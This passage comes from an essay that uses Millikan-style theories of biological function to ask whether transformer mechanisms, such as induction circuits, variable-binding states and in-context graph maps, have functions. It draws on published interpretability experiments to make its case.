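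Roloff thinks the broader theory lets in too much. Hard rocks on a hillside outlast soft ones, but we don't want to say their hardness has a function. The words "within a population" are supposed to exclude such cases, but in Roloff's view nobody had yet defined a population in a way that does so. *Functions and Populations* (Garson 2024) has since defined a population as a collection of individuals that affect one another's chances of persisting or reproducing. Rocks that weather side by side have little effect on one another, so they would probably not count. Roloff also considers persistence functions a marginal case at best, because he thinks they explain less than functions that come from reproduction.

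The mechanisms inside a network, on the other hand, do affect one another, because training changes all of them to reduce a single loss. Once one mechanism predicts a certain kind of token well, little error remains on those tokens, so gradient descent does little to build another mechanism for the same job. Networks may therefore fit Garson's definition better than rocks do, though he developed it for biology.

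### Weights, heads and operations

If training does give functions, it matters which things receive them. The candidates include a single weight, a whole attention head (one of several in each layer that work in parallel and have separate weights), and the operation that a head carries out at one position in one text.

A single weight is a poor candidate because its effect depends on thousands of other weights. It might have a persistence function, but we could hardly describe that function on its own.

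A head is large enough to do something we can describe, but heads are not copies of one another. Within a network, they start from different random values. Separately trained networks often develop similar heads, but only because similar training pushes them in the same direction, much as birds and bats both have wings without a winged common ancestor. (Heads do form a copied family when a company installs the finished model on thousands of machines, and each copy would then keep whatever function training gave the original.)

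A head's operations come closest to forming a copied family during training. A transformer applies the same weights at every position in every text, so each head repeats its operation a great many times. Later operations resemble earlier ones because the weights change little in between, and the weights keep roughly the same values because the earlier operations improved predictions. This is very like the animal that repeats a rewarded behaviour. Garson's doubt applies here too, since we could also say that the head retains a disposition and exercises it repeatedly.

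We don't have to choose between these options here, because the mechanism has the same function on both. Whether its operations are copies or its weights persist, the same effect on predictions explains why it is there. Someone who thinks functions require copying and denies that the operations are copies can reject both options, but they will probably also have to deny functions to much of what animals learn.

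### How an induction circuit works

The best-understood mechanism of in-context learning is the induction circuit. When a token recurs in a text, the circuit raises the probability the model assigns to the token that followed it the first time. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with the opening of a Harry Potter novel, where "Dursley" follows "Mrs" more than once.

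An attention head combines information from different positions by matching. The current position supplies a list of numbers called a query, and each position up to and including the current one supplies a list called a key. The better a key matches the query, the more information the head copies from that position. The circuit uses two heads in different layers:

1. Early in the network, a previous-token head copies into each token's list some information about the token before it. The list for the first "Dursley" now also carries the information that "Mrs" came just before.
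2. The text reaches "Mrs" again. In a later layer, the induction head forms a query that matches keys carrying the information "preceded by Mrs". The key for "Dursley" matches, so the head draws mainly on that position.
3. The induction head copies information about "Dursley" to the current position, which raises the probability of "Dursley" as the next token.

The induction head cannot continue a repeated sequence on its own. In the sequence ABCAB, the example in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), C should come next. The head can find C only because an earlier head has already added information about B to the list of numbers that represents C. The circuit therefore normally needs at least two layers.

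For simplicity we can treat "Mrs" and "Dursley" as single tokens, but the rule does not depend on what the tokens are. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by testing models on random tokens that repeat in the same order. A model could not have memorised these sequences, so a head that completes them must use the relation between positions. In this respect an induction circuit resembles Millikan's ordinary adding machine rather than the one with a huge chart of sums. The circuit can also make a prediction worse while doing what it usually does. When "Mrs Potter" first appears in the passage, a model with induction heads gives "Potter" a lower probability than it did before the heads formed, because "Dursley" has followed every earlier "Mrs".

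Larger models have more flexible induction heads. In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) gave Alibaba's Qwen2.5 a text that mentions both San Antonio and San Francisco, then returns to the Alamo and breaks off after "San". An induction head in an early layer drew about equally on "Antonio" and "Francisco", while one in a later layer drew more on "Antonio", the correct answer. So some of these heads use the surrounding context as well as the repeated token.

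### How the circuit forms

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. Early in training the difference was under 0.15 nats (their unit of loss). Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training text, it rose to about 0.4 nats and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability late in the text as near the start, on a geometric average. Induction heads appeared in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

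Two events can coincide without one causing the other, so they also intervened. They altered the architecture so that a key could combine information about its own token and the previous one, which removes the need for a previous-token head. One-layer models with this change did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than before. They also removed individual heads from small trained models. In attention-only models, almost all in-context learning, by their measure, came from the induction heads.

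They were more cautious about large models, for which they had no removal experiments and sometimes only 15 snapshots of training. Perhaps a more general ability to combine layers appeared at that point and made possible both induction heads and other mechanisms. Saanum and colleagues have since removed the induction heads from Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion weights. The two smaller models then predicted patterned sequences of random tokens only at chance level, and the largest did much worse than before. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. But these sequences consist entirely of repeated patterns, which induction heads are good at predicting, so the result does not show how much the heads contribute when a model follows instructions or works out an unfamiliar task.

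The abruptness of the change is hard to explain by selection. Gradient descent works by small improvements, and half an induction circuit may not improve anything. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, held selected activations fixed during training and found three smaller circuits that interact to produce induction heads. If these circuits help only once all three are in place, something else has to explain how each starts to form. Biologists often explain complex organs by saying that the parts first did another job, and something similar seems to happen in small transformers.

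### Selected, or a by-product?

A trait can have a function even if nobody intended it to, because its function depends on why it lasted. Hearts have the function of pumping blood, for example, though nobody designed them for it. Researchers often call in-context learning "emergent" because transformers acquire it without anybody explicitly training them to, but this doesn't show that it is a by-product with no function.

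Lampinen and colleagues give a general reason to expect training to favour the use of context. They propose that some kind of in-context learning will arise from training on any collection of sequences in which the best predictor that uses all the earlier tokens does better than the best predictor that uses only the current token and its position. Their simplest example is a network trained to reproduce a list of numbers after a delay, which can then do the same with lists it has never encountered. Ordinary text easily meets the condition, since a pronoun or a character's name is much easier to predict from what came before. But the argument leaves open which kind of in-context learning will appear, and it does not show that training favoured any particular mechanism.

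Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, tested how in-context learning depends on the training data. They trained transformers on sequences of eight labelled pictures of handwritten characters, followed by a ninth picture whose label the model had to predict. Each character had the same label throughout training, so the model could memorise the labels in its weights, which is called in-weights learning. In some sequences, which they called "bursty", the ninth character also appeared three times among the first eight, so the model could find its label there instead. They then tested for in-context learning with characters the model had not seen before, randomly assigning the labels 0 and 1 for each sequence.

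In-context learning was stronger with more bursty sequences and with more characters, each of which then came up less often. It was also stronger when a character could have several labels, provided the label stayed the same within a sequence, and when different people's drawings made a character harder to recognise. Most of these changes make memorising harder or less useful. Ordinary language has similar features, such as rare names that come up many times in one document and nowhere else. Chan and colleagues at first found a trade-off between in-context learning and memorising. Both were strong in the same model when a few characters were very common and most were rare, with roughly the skew found in natural languages. Even then, the model never memorised the rare characters. Recurrent networks, an older design, did not acquire in-context learning from the same data.

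These experiments are good evidence for selection. They varied how useful the context was, and the mechanism became stronger or weaker accordingly. If in-context learning resulted from the transformer design alone, the data should have mattered much less. The experiments also included something like a competitor without the trait, since a network could reduce its loss by memorising instead.

The test used new characters and random labels that never occurred in training, but the tested ability need not be a by-product of the one that training favoured. A mechanism that finds an earlier picture of the same character and copies its label does the same thing whether or not the character is new. Its function therefore covers new characters under Millikan's rule about generality, by which the fruit flies' thick skins have the function of insulation. This argument would not apply to a model that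 had memorised a list of cases, but such a model would have failed the test.

### What it means that the ability can fade

Chan and colleagues stopped training after about 500,000 steps. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, used a similar task and trained for up to 50 million. In-context learning appeared and then slowly declined, while in-weights learning increased and the loss kept falling. In-context learning declined even though every training sequence contained the answer, so it alone could have solved the task. Making the model deeper did not consistently slow the decline. Using more characters did slow it, as did a moderate skew towards common ones. L2 regularization, which penalises large weights, seemed to prevent it.

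The decline does not show that in-context learning never had a function. Fish that live in dark caves have often lost their eyes, but their ancestors' eyes were still useful. If anything, the decline fits the selection account, because gradient descent kept changing the network until a better solution to that task replaced in-context learning. But if training favours in-context learning only for a while, whatever remains of it in a finished model might be a leftover that training no longer supported.

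Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, examined the replacement in a two-layer transformer. The final strategy was a hybrid. The network had memorised which label went with which character, but it gave that label only if the label appeared somewhere in the context, even next to the wrong character. To test which strategy the network was using, they swapped the two labels in the context. As training went on, its answers shifted from the swapped label, which indicates reliance on the context, to the original label, which indicates reliance on memory.

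Most of the circuit remained after the change. In the first layer, the heads stopped copying information from the previous token and began attending to their own position. The second-layer heads, which had been the induction heads, hardly changed. When Singh and colleagues replaced the second-layer weights in earlier versions of the network with those from the end of training, the network behaved much as before at every stage after the very beginning. The two strategies therefore shared the second layer and competed for the first, which is the sort of mutual influence that Garson's definition of a population requires.

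The sharing also helps with the difficulty about half-built circuits. The network learned very slowly when the researchers trained it on data that required in-context learning, but it learned quickly when they supplied second-layer weights that had developed as part of the hybrid strategy. So in their network, in-context learning appeared partly because some of its components were also useful for something else.

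They summarise the competition in a small mathematical model. Leaving out some detail, its loss is

L = (L₁ + μ) × L₂ + α × (interference between the strategies)

where L₁ is the error of the in-context strategy and L₂ that of the hybrid. Both errors depend on two shared components, and each also depends on a component of its own. If μ is greater than zero, perfecting the in-context strategy still leaves some loss, whereas perfecting the hybrid removes the whole first term. The hybrid's own component is larger and so takes longer to learn. In simulations, the in-context strategy therefore rises first and then gives way. If μ is zero, the faster strategy wins and stays. Singh and colleagues reasoned that in-context learning would be no worse than its rival if the matching picture in the context was identical to the final one, and not just another drawing of the same character. When they trained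 on such data, it persisted, both in the small network and in a 12-layer one.

Language models are probably closer to the case in which in-context learning persists. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) concludes that we should generally expect in-context learning to fade when it ends up predicting worse than in-weights learning, and describes a synthetic task on which it had not completely disappeared after millions of steps. A model cannot memorise in advance what a name will refer to in a document it has never processed, so in-weights learning cannot catch up with in-context learning on much of ordinary text. This fits with Olsson and colleagues' finding that in-context learning stayed level after its sudden rise, though they measured a much broader ability than matching labels.

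The experiment also shows that we cannot tell a head's function from its name. Early in training, the second-layer heads helped complete repeated patterns. Later they did much the same thing, copying a label from the context, but as part of a strategy that did not involve completing patterns. It is safer to say that these heads have the function of copying the label they attend to, and that completing patterns was for a time the function of the whole circuit.

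### The function of the induction circuit

The induction circuit has the relational function of making more probable, as the next token, whichever token followed an earlier occurrence of the current token in the same context. The adaptor is the earlier text. If "Dursley" followed the current token there, the circuit's adapted function is to make "Dursley" more probable. Doing so also serves the more remote function of reducing prediction error. Whether the function extends to the people and things the text is about is a further question.

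Other mechanisms will need their own evidence, and some may have no such function. One test is to remove the mechanism at many points during training and measure the loss on ordinary training text. If the loss never rises, training probably did not favour the mechanism for its effects. Testing only the finished model could miss a function the mechanism had before another replaced it. A second test is to train a new network on data in which the supposed effect cannot improve predictions. If the mechanism forms just as readily, its usefulness does not explain why it is there.

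Singh and colleagues ran something close to the second test. They trained a network on data that the hybrid strategy could solve but in-context learning could not. For part of the training run, the network's second-layer weights were still good enough to let another network learn in context quickly. In-context learning had never reduced the loss in the original network, so its second-layer heads were suited to in-context learning only as a by-product.

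## What function does a new variable binding inherit?

The induction circuit cannot answer the blick prompt on its own. When "blick" comes up again in "blick = 7, dax = 4, print(blick)", the circuit raises the probability of the equals sign, because that followed "blick" the first time. To print 7, a model also needs a mechanism that connects names with their values. If training favoured such a mechanism because it makes this connection, we can work out what the state linking blick to 7 inherits in the same way as for the bee dance.

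### The inheritance table

The adaptor here is the text "blick = 7". The left column lists what the mechanism is supposed to do in any context, the middle column lists what it is supposed to do in this one, and the right column lists what the new state inherits.

| Binding mechanism, in every context | Binding mechanism, in this context | This particular state |
|---|---|---|
| Build a state that links a name to the value the text assigns to it | Build a state that links blick to 7 | No inherited function, because the state does not build itself |
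| Make the assigned value the answer to a later question about the name | Make 7 the answer to a later question about blick | Make 7 the answer to a later question about blick |
| Reduce prediction error | Reduce prediction error | Reduce prediction error |

The functions in the left-hand column come from training. The prompt determines only what they currently require. If the prompt had contained "blick = 4", they would have required a link to 4.

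The mechanism should also build a state for "dax = 4", even though the prompt never asks about dax. The model processes the text from left to right, so it cannot take later questions into account. The dax state has the function of making 4 the answer to a question about dax even if no such question comes, just as a chameleon's green skin has the function of hiding it even on days when no predator comes near.

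The table is only correct if the mechanism, the state and the answer meet the three conditions in Roloff's definition of a derived function.

### Does the mechanism have both functions?

The producer must have two proper functions, here building the link and thereby making the linked value the answer. So training must have favoured the mechanism for these effects. The clearest evidence comes from the small transformer that Wu and colleagues trained on 17-line programs, because they tracked its training from the first step.

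For the first 800 steps the model learned only that the answer is a number, and about 12% of its answers were right. Its accuracy then rose to 56%, mainly through shortcuts such as answering with the number on the first line, which was often right because the programs tended to have the starting number of a long chain near the top. From about step 34,000, the model learned to follow the assignments, and its accuracy rose above 99%. Five more training runs with different random starting weights went through the same three phases.

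If the mechanism formed because it improved predictions, it should not form where a shortcut predicts just as well. Wu and colleagues report something like this from their early experiments, where models trained on programs with shorter chains or fewer irrelevant assignments relied on shortcuts and did not develop a real binding mechanism. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks on a different task, matching entities with attributes. The variety of the training data again determined whether a general binding mechanism formed, and the network's design made no difference.

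The evidence about large language models is less direct, because the experiments described below examined them only after training. The claim that training favoured a binding mechanism in these models rests on the general argument that a model will predict ordinary text better if it keeps track of what goes with what. I think this argument is strong, but we cannot tell from it which parts of the network are the producer.

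### Does the answer come by way of the state?

The mechanism must also use the state to produce the answer 7, and a correct answer does not prove that it did. Wu and colleagues' model shows how a model can answer correctly without using the state. They swapped activations to trace how the number at the start of a chain reaches the output. In most programs, it moves along the chain line by line in the middle layers and reaches the variable in the final line at about the tenth of the model's twelve layers. But when the number is on the first line and the chain has at least two links, it goes directly to the end of the program after a single layer. The first-line shortcut had remained, and the general mechanism had developed on top of it.

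In those programs the model gives the right value for a variable without relying on any link between the variable and its value. The activations that carry the number may have a function, but it comes from the shortcut, which relates the answer to the first line and not to the variable's name. The difference shows up when programs are shorter or longer than the training programs, which all had 16 assignments. When Wu and colleagues tested the model on programs of 2 to 25 lines, it remained accurate if the answer was on the second line or later, but if the answer was on the first line, accuracy dropped sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17.

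### Did the mechanism make the state in the right way?

The remaining condition is that the mechanism produced the state in at least approximately the Normal way. An ordinary run on the blick prompt should meet this condition, since the model applies the same weights to the same kind of text as it did in training.

In many experiments on binding, researchers alter a model's activations and observe how the answer changes. An altered state may produce the answer 4 as reliably as an ordinary one, but it does not inherit the function of doing so, because no binding mechanism made it. Green paint on a brown chameleon likewise inherits no function from the animal's color-changing mechanism. The experiments are still good evidence about ordinary states, because the later layers process both kinds of state in the same way.

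When researchers copy activations from a run on one text into a run on another, the activations should keep the function they had in the first run, because the mechanism made them in response to the first text. They are like a bee dance filmed in one hive and replayed in another.

### A tag shared by two states

The experiments suggest that the link between blick and 7 is sometimes a single state in one place, as the table's phrase "a state that links blick to 7" implies, but that it can also consist of two states that match.

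Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave LLaMA-30b, a language model from Meta, short contexts which stated, for example, that Alice lived in the capital of France and Bob in that of Thailand. They then asked which city one of the two lived in. Their hypothesis was that the model adds a tag, which they call a binding ID, to the activations for each name and each country:

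activations at a name = vector for that name + name tag *k*

activations at a country = vector for that country + country tag *k*

Here *k* is 0 for the first pair and 1 for the second. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country whose tag goes with Bob's.

Feng and Steinhardt could not observe the tags, but they could estimate the difference between tag 0 and tag 1 by averaging over 500 samples. Adding this difference to one state and subtracting it from the other exchanges their tags. Without any change, the model was right 99% of the time about the first person and 100% about the second (after a correction for its bias towards countries mentioned later). When they exchanged the tags of the two countries, accuracy fell to 0% and 3%. Guessing between the two countries would have scored about 50%, so the model was consistently giving the other person's city. Exchanging the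 names' tags had the same effect. When they exchanged both sets of tags, accuracy returned to 97% and 99%. Adding random vectors of the same size barely changed accuracy.

The most informative result is that the two exchanges cancel out, which means the answer depends on whether the tags match, not on which tag either state has. A cloakroom works similarly. The attendant gives you a ticket numbered 31 and pins 31 on your coat. Neither number alone identifies the coat's owner, but matching them gets you the right coat.

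If blick and 7 carry tags like these, the adapted device is the pair of tagged states. Roloff's definition does not require a device to be in one place, and a bee dance is also spread over many runs. The pair still has the function listed in the table, because the mechanism makes 7 the answer by giving blick and 7 matching tags.

But Feng and Steinhardt found a different arrangement in a multiple-choice task where the options come before the question, for example "C: Negative" and "A: Positive". LLaMA-30b could not do this task, so they used tulu-13b, a related model further trained to follow instructions. They copied activations from a context with the letters swapped. Copying only the last two tokens of each option, the end of the word and the space after it, changed the model's answers almost completely, although those tokens were identical in the two contexts. So in this task a single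 state at the end of each option carries the link between the option and its letter, as the table suggests.

Feng and Steinhardt studied how activations store a binding, not how the model constructs those activations. We therefore learn a lot from their experiments about the product and something about its use, but little about the producer.

They also tested a task that requires more than recall. The context stays the same, but the question adds facts such as "The person living in Paris likes tan" and asks what colour Alice likes. LLaMA-65b was right on 73% and 79% of these questions. Exchanging one set of tags reduced accuracy to between 24% and 28%, and exchanging both restored it to 71% and 77%. The model therefore uses the same tags when it reasons from a binding. This suggests that the state's function is to make 7 available for whatever depends on the value of blick, including a line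 such as "print(blick + 1)", and not only to make 7 the answer to a later question about blick.

### Is there a link before the question arrives?

But the model might not link a word to its number until a question requires it. It could just store each token and, when asked about blick, look back for the earlier "blick" and read off the number beside it. Then the states from the first part of the prompt would have no linking function to inherit. The only adapted device would be a short-lived state at the end of the prompt, which carries 7 to the output.

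We can test this because a transformer's activations at one position depend only on that token and the ones before it. The activations at "7" are therefore the same whatever question follows. If changing them alters the answer, and does so only by changing which items are paired, then the information about the link was there before the question. The activations at the first "blick" can't carry information about 7, which comes later, so the earliest place for a complete link is the position of "7".

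Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, ran this kind of test on Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In their stories, two characters in a restaurant each fill a container with a drink, and the question asks what one of them believes a container holds. Each experiment used 80 cases that the model answered correctly. They ran the model on a story and on a version with its two sentences in the opposite order, then moved the activations for each drink from the second run into the first. These activations came from the same drink words and differed mainly in whether the drink, its container and its character had come first or second. The model then answered with the other drink, for example beer instead of coffee. The effect was strongest in layers 33 to 38.

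So in this model, the position of the drink already carries information about which character and container it belongs to before the question. Prakash and colleagues also took the activations at the last token of a story with other drinks, where tea came first and was the answer, and copied them into the last token of the original story. Copying from layers 34 to 52 made the model answer beer, the first drink in the original story, which was not the right answer to either story. Copying from layers after 56 made it answer tea in all 80 cases. The last token therefore first carries something like "the first drink", and the model fetches the drink itself only between layers 52 and 56. Prakash and colleagues use the term "lookback" for this pattern, in which the model leaves information at an earlier token and looks it up when needed.

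Millikan's principle that each stage in a series has the function of bringing about the next fits this case. The state at the drink's position has the function of making that drink the answer to a suitable question, and the state at the end of the prompt has the function of retrieving it, so we do not have to choose one of them as the only bearer of the function.

Each line of a program seems to hold its own link between tokens, although one of Wu and colleagues' results seems to favour the view that nothing links them in advance. Wu and colleagues trained linear probes to read the value of every variable from the activations at the end of each line. The best probe was right about 31% of the time for variables that had a value, and it recovered the complete list of values for only 9% of lines. So the model does not seem to keep a running table of all the variables, at least not in a form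 that a simple probe can find. But the researchers also identified 10 directions in the activations on the right-hand side of an assignment that carry the number, and 26 that carry the variable's name. Exchanging the activations along only the first set with those from another program had the expected effect on the answer 92% of the time, and exchanging those along only the second set did so 87% of the time.

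They suggest that the model tracks only the information it needs to resolve a variable. The question comes in the last line, so this cannot mean the information needed to answer that particular question. When a number passes from "b = 8" to "q = b" before the last line, it does so whichever variable the last line names.

The second line, "q = b", also shows how adapted devices can build on one another. It does not contain 8, so the adaptor for the state that links q to 8 includes another in-context state, the one that links b to 8. Millikan allows for this, since a device with a derived function can help to produce another.

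It is still unclear whether the tags in larger models are links. In one of Feng and Steinhardt's other tasks, the context reads "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively." They extracted tags from several tasks and used them in the original one, with three people, so that guessing would give 33% accuracy. Tags from the "respectively" sentences gave 87%, against 88% for the task's own tags. But "respectively", the word that settles who lives where, comes after "France", so the activations at "France" cannot depend on it. France probably received its tag because it was the first country. Prakash and colleagues likewise describe their tags as marking order of appearance. One could argue, then, that the tags only record order, and that the model first connects Alice with France when it answers the question.

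I don't think this follows, at least if we accept Millikan's theory, in which a state's function depends on how earlier states of its kind helped. A record that France came first would not improve many predictions by itself. It helps because the mechanism that answers questions selects the country whose tag matches the name's tag, and because things with matching tags usually belonged together in the text. The matching tags therefore have the function of making France's capital the answer to a question about Alice, whatever cue the model used to assign them.

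### More than one way to look up an answer

The experiments by Feng and Steinhardt and by Prakash and colleagues mostly used two or three pairs. *Mixing Mechanisms* tested up to 20 pairs in nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights, and found that models combine three ways of looking up an answer.

The experiment again copies activations at the last token from one run to another. Suppose the original prompt says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. In the other prompt Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. After the copying, the model continues with the original list, and its answer depends on what the copied activations carry:

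- If they carry the position of the pair, the answer is jam, because Ann's pair came second in the other prompt and jam is second in the original.
- If they carry the name in the question, the answer is ale, because Ann loves ale in the original.
- If they carry a pointer to the answer itself, the answer is pie.

In lists of 20, position determined the answer near the beginning and end. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of a small Gemma model's answers, and the other two signals had more influence. A mathematical model that combines all three signals predicted the language models' next-token probabilities with 95% agreement.

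The model needs the pointer because a transformer's activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. In "Tim loves tea", the activations at "Tim" therefore cannot carry information about tea. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model has to use "tea" to find a pointer to "Tim" and then follow it back. So the state that leads the model to answer 7 when asked about blick may differ from the one it uses to answer "Which variable is 7?".

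This doesn't change the table, which describes what the mechanism achieves and not how. Some animals match their background by changing colour and others by moving, but in both cases the function is to produce a match. In a long prompt, though, the link between one name and its value may consist of several overlapping states rather than one, each with the function of making that value the answer. If the three signals come from different mechanisms, each mechanism passes on the function separately.

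### Any name, any value, any relation?

The first row of the table refers to "a name" and "the value", and how much these terms cover depends on how general the binding mechanism is. The mechanism could resemble Millikan's ordinary adding machine or her adding machine with a huge chart of answers. Because "blick" is a made-up name, a model with only a chart would have no function that applied to it.

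Li and Webb's main experiments show how training can produce either. They trained models with the same settings as GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on patterns of arbitrary tokens. After an example such as "lamp river river", the prompt "cloud fork" should continue with "fork". After "lamp river lamp", it should continue with "cloud". A model that solves this for any tokens must treat them as filling roles, A or B. To test for this, Li and Webb took the activations at the third token of the example, subtracted the average for one role and added the average for the other. They measured how often this switched the answer to the one the opposite rule would give, which they called the flip rate.

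With 50 tokens the flip rate was 0%, and with 500 or more it was close to 100%. With 100 tokens and two rules it was 5%, but it rose to 95% when the training data contained ten rules. In another experiment, some tokens always had the same role during training. When all tokens did, the models still answered new prompts of the same sort almost perfectly, but the flip rate fell from 98% to near zero. A model with a small vocabulary then failed when the test reversed the roles. These models had learned which tokens go with which role, and in Millikan's terms their function did not extend to new pairings.

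However, the swap test may miss some general mechanisms, because models with a larger vocabulary handled reversed roles well even after such training. Li and Webb measured the flip rate when a model first reached 95% accuracy, but in some of the small-vocabulary models the rate rose sharply with much longer training. Perhaps a general mechanism can replace a chart, as one replaced the shortcuts in Wu and colleagues' model.

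Wu and colleagues also trained another model without 10% of the letter-digit pairs, and it did about as well on the missing pairs as the original model. It also makes sense to describe the function without a limit on chain length, since the original model, trained on chains of at most four assignments, followed chains of up to 13, provided the answer was not near the top of the program. But the names were still familiar letters, unlike blick.

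Large models have been trained on far more varied text and can handle arbitrary tokens. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama3-70B the same kind of pattern, with two complete examples and tokens drawn at random from its English vocabulary. It was right 95% of the time. They found three groups of attention heads. Those in early layers mark the items in each example by role, those in middle layers predict which role comes next, and those in later layers fetch the token that has this role in the unfinished example. They identified the first two groups by swapping activations between prompts in which the same token had different roles, which moved the model's answer towards the token with the other role. As they removed the heads with the largest effects, the probability of the right answer soon fell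 to zero. Removing other heads from the same layers had this effect only when almost all of them were gone.

Here the model binds tokens to roles that the text never names. But the output of the heads that mark roles still carries some information about which token it is. This might be a by-product, or it might improve predictions in ordinary text, where words tend to have typical roles. If it does improve them, the relational function of these heads is a little less general than "any token".

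Values that are several tokens long are harder to locate. In a task from Feng and Steinhardt that pairs names with short biographies, replacing the activations at a biography's first token did not transfer the biography, since the information was spread over the whole passage. "Blick" may also be more than one token long. This makes the link harder to locate, but it is not a reason to think that the mechanism has a different function in such cases.

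Feng and Steinhardt's tags mark things as belonging together but do not seem to specify the relation between them. The tags worked across tasks about where people live, what food they like and which shapes have which colours, although they transferred less well in some cases. Tags from the food task gave 80% accuracy in the original task and tags from the colour task 71%, while tags from the biographies gave only 47%. The tags also worked when three things belonged together, as in "Carol from Italy likes arts". If the tags only mark Alice and France as belonging together, the fact that she *lives* there must come from somewhere else in the activations. In the blick prompt, the tags alone would have the function of making 7 available for questions about blick, and something else would have to determine that 7 is the value of the variable blick.

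A variable's value can depend on more than its name, since a program may use the same name in two functions with a different value in each. Saanum and colleagues tested a similar case with sequences of random tokens, where the token that follows another depends on the block it is in. Some induction heads learned to select the earlier token from the right kind of block. When the researchers removed one head from the model with 1.5 billion weights, an induction head in the next layer still found tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it almost completely lost the ability to choose those from the right block. A relational function can thus take several things as its adaptor, here the token and its surroundings.

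Reliability does not limit the function in the same way. The mechanism can have the function of linking the tenth pair in a list of 20 even though the model may often get that pair wrong, just as babies' ability to survive in freezing water can have a function even though it rarely saves anyone. Whether the mechanism has this function depends on whether the explanation of its past successes also covers the tenth pair. That explanation would not cover a task that the model performs by another mechanism, such as the multiple-choice task, where the link has a different form and may have its own history.

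Also, not every pair in a prompt produces a link for later use. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) studied how Google's Gemma-2 2B handles prompts that give a few examples of a task, such as countries with their capitals, and then a new country. Information from each country passes to the position of its capital, and from there to the end of the prompt. When the researchers replaced the activations that feed this last step with those from different examples of the same task, the model performed as well as before. When the replacements came from examples that broke the relation between country and capital, it largely failed. So the information that reaches the end of the prompt is about the task, not the particular pairs. If the prompt pairs France with Paris and then gives Peru, the state at "Paris" has the function of helping the model answer "Lima".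 It could also have the function of making Paris the answer to a question about France only if a mechanism like the one in the table had also contributed to that state.

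## Does a map of a graph built from the prompt inherit a function?

A link between blick and 7 has an obvious use, since the model may need the value on a later line. It is less obvious what use a model has for the layout of a grid of words that exists only in its prompt, even though researchers can recover that layout from its activations. A state inherits a function only if its producer is supposed to use it to bring something about, and since 2025 several groups have disagreed about whether models use such a map for anything.

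### How the map appears

Park and colleagues, in *ICLR*, put 16 common words at random on a four-by-four grid and linked each word to those directly beside, above and below it. In mathematics, a set of items joined by links is called a graph. They generated random walks between neighbours, such as "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera", and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B had to continue the walk from text that never mentioned a grid.

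A word's activations differ each time it appears, so Park and colleagues averaged them for each word over the latest 50 words. They ran 16 prompts, each starting from a different word, to make sure that every word came up in that window. They then plotted the 16 averages in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The plot shows no grid after a short text, but after a long one it shows a recognisable grid, slightly stretched in the middle because the walk passes through the central words more often.

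The same thing happened with words arranged on a ring or a honeycomb, and in several other models from Meta and Google. One ring had "apple" and "orange" on opposite sides. Their activations were close together in the model's sixth layer, as expected of two fruits, but by about layer 26 they were at nearly opposite points.

To measure the fit between activations and graph, Park and colleagues used a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

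E = sum over all pairs of words i and j of A(i, j) × (distance between hᵢ and hⱼ)²

Here hᵢ is the average activation for word i, and A(i, j) is 1 if the two words are linked and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when linked words have similar activations.

Suppose a two-by-two grid has "apple" and "sand" in the top row and "math" and "code" below them, and the averages are two-dimensional and lie at the corners of a unit square in the same arrangement. Each of the four linked pairs is at distance 1, so the energy is 4, counting each pair once. If "sand" and "code" change places in the activations but not on the grid, two linked pairs now lie on a diagonal, with a squared distance of 2, and the energy rises to 6. Shrinking the square would also lower the energy without improving the fit, so researchers often divide the energy by the sum of squared distances between all pairs, linked or not.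 That sum is 8 in both arrangements, so the ratio is 0.5 when the arrangement matches the grid and 0.75 when the two words are swapped.

In Llama, the energy fell as the text grew longer and reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to improve quickly. Park and colleagues concluded that the model reorganises its representations to fit the graph, and that this allows it to do the task. They also proved that principal component analysis would produce a standard drawing of the graph from activations with the lowest possible energy (short of collapsing to a point), so the picture is unlikely to be an accident of the method.

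They also tried words that already have a structure. Earlier work had found that models represent the days of the week in a circle, so they shuffled the days and linked them in a new ring. The original circle still took up the two directions of greatest variation in the activations, and the new ring was in the third and fourth. But with enough text, the model's predictions followed the new ring. So how prominent a structure is in the activations is a poor guide to how much it affects the output.

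### Recalling pairs instead of using a map

An induction circuit can do this task without a map by copying a word that followed the current one earlier in the text. Each word in a random walk is a neighbour of the one before it, so any word copied this way is a valid next step.

Arditi (2026) tested this explanation on Llama-3.1-8B and the four-by-four grid in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, a post for the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR. Using repeated random tokens, he ranked all 1,024 of the model's attention heads twice, once by how much they behaved like induction heads and once by how much they behaved like previous-token heads, and then switched off the top heads in each ranking. He measured accuracy as the total probability the model gave to valid next words.

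| Heads switched off | Accuracy after a long walk | Grid in the averaged activations |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | Clear |
| 32 other heads, chosen at random | about 0.85 | Not reported |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | Still there |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | Disrupted |

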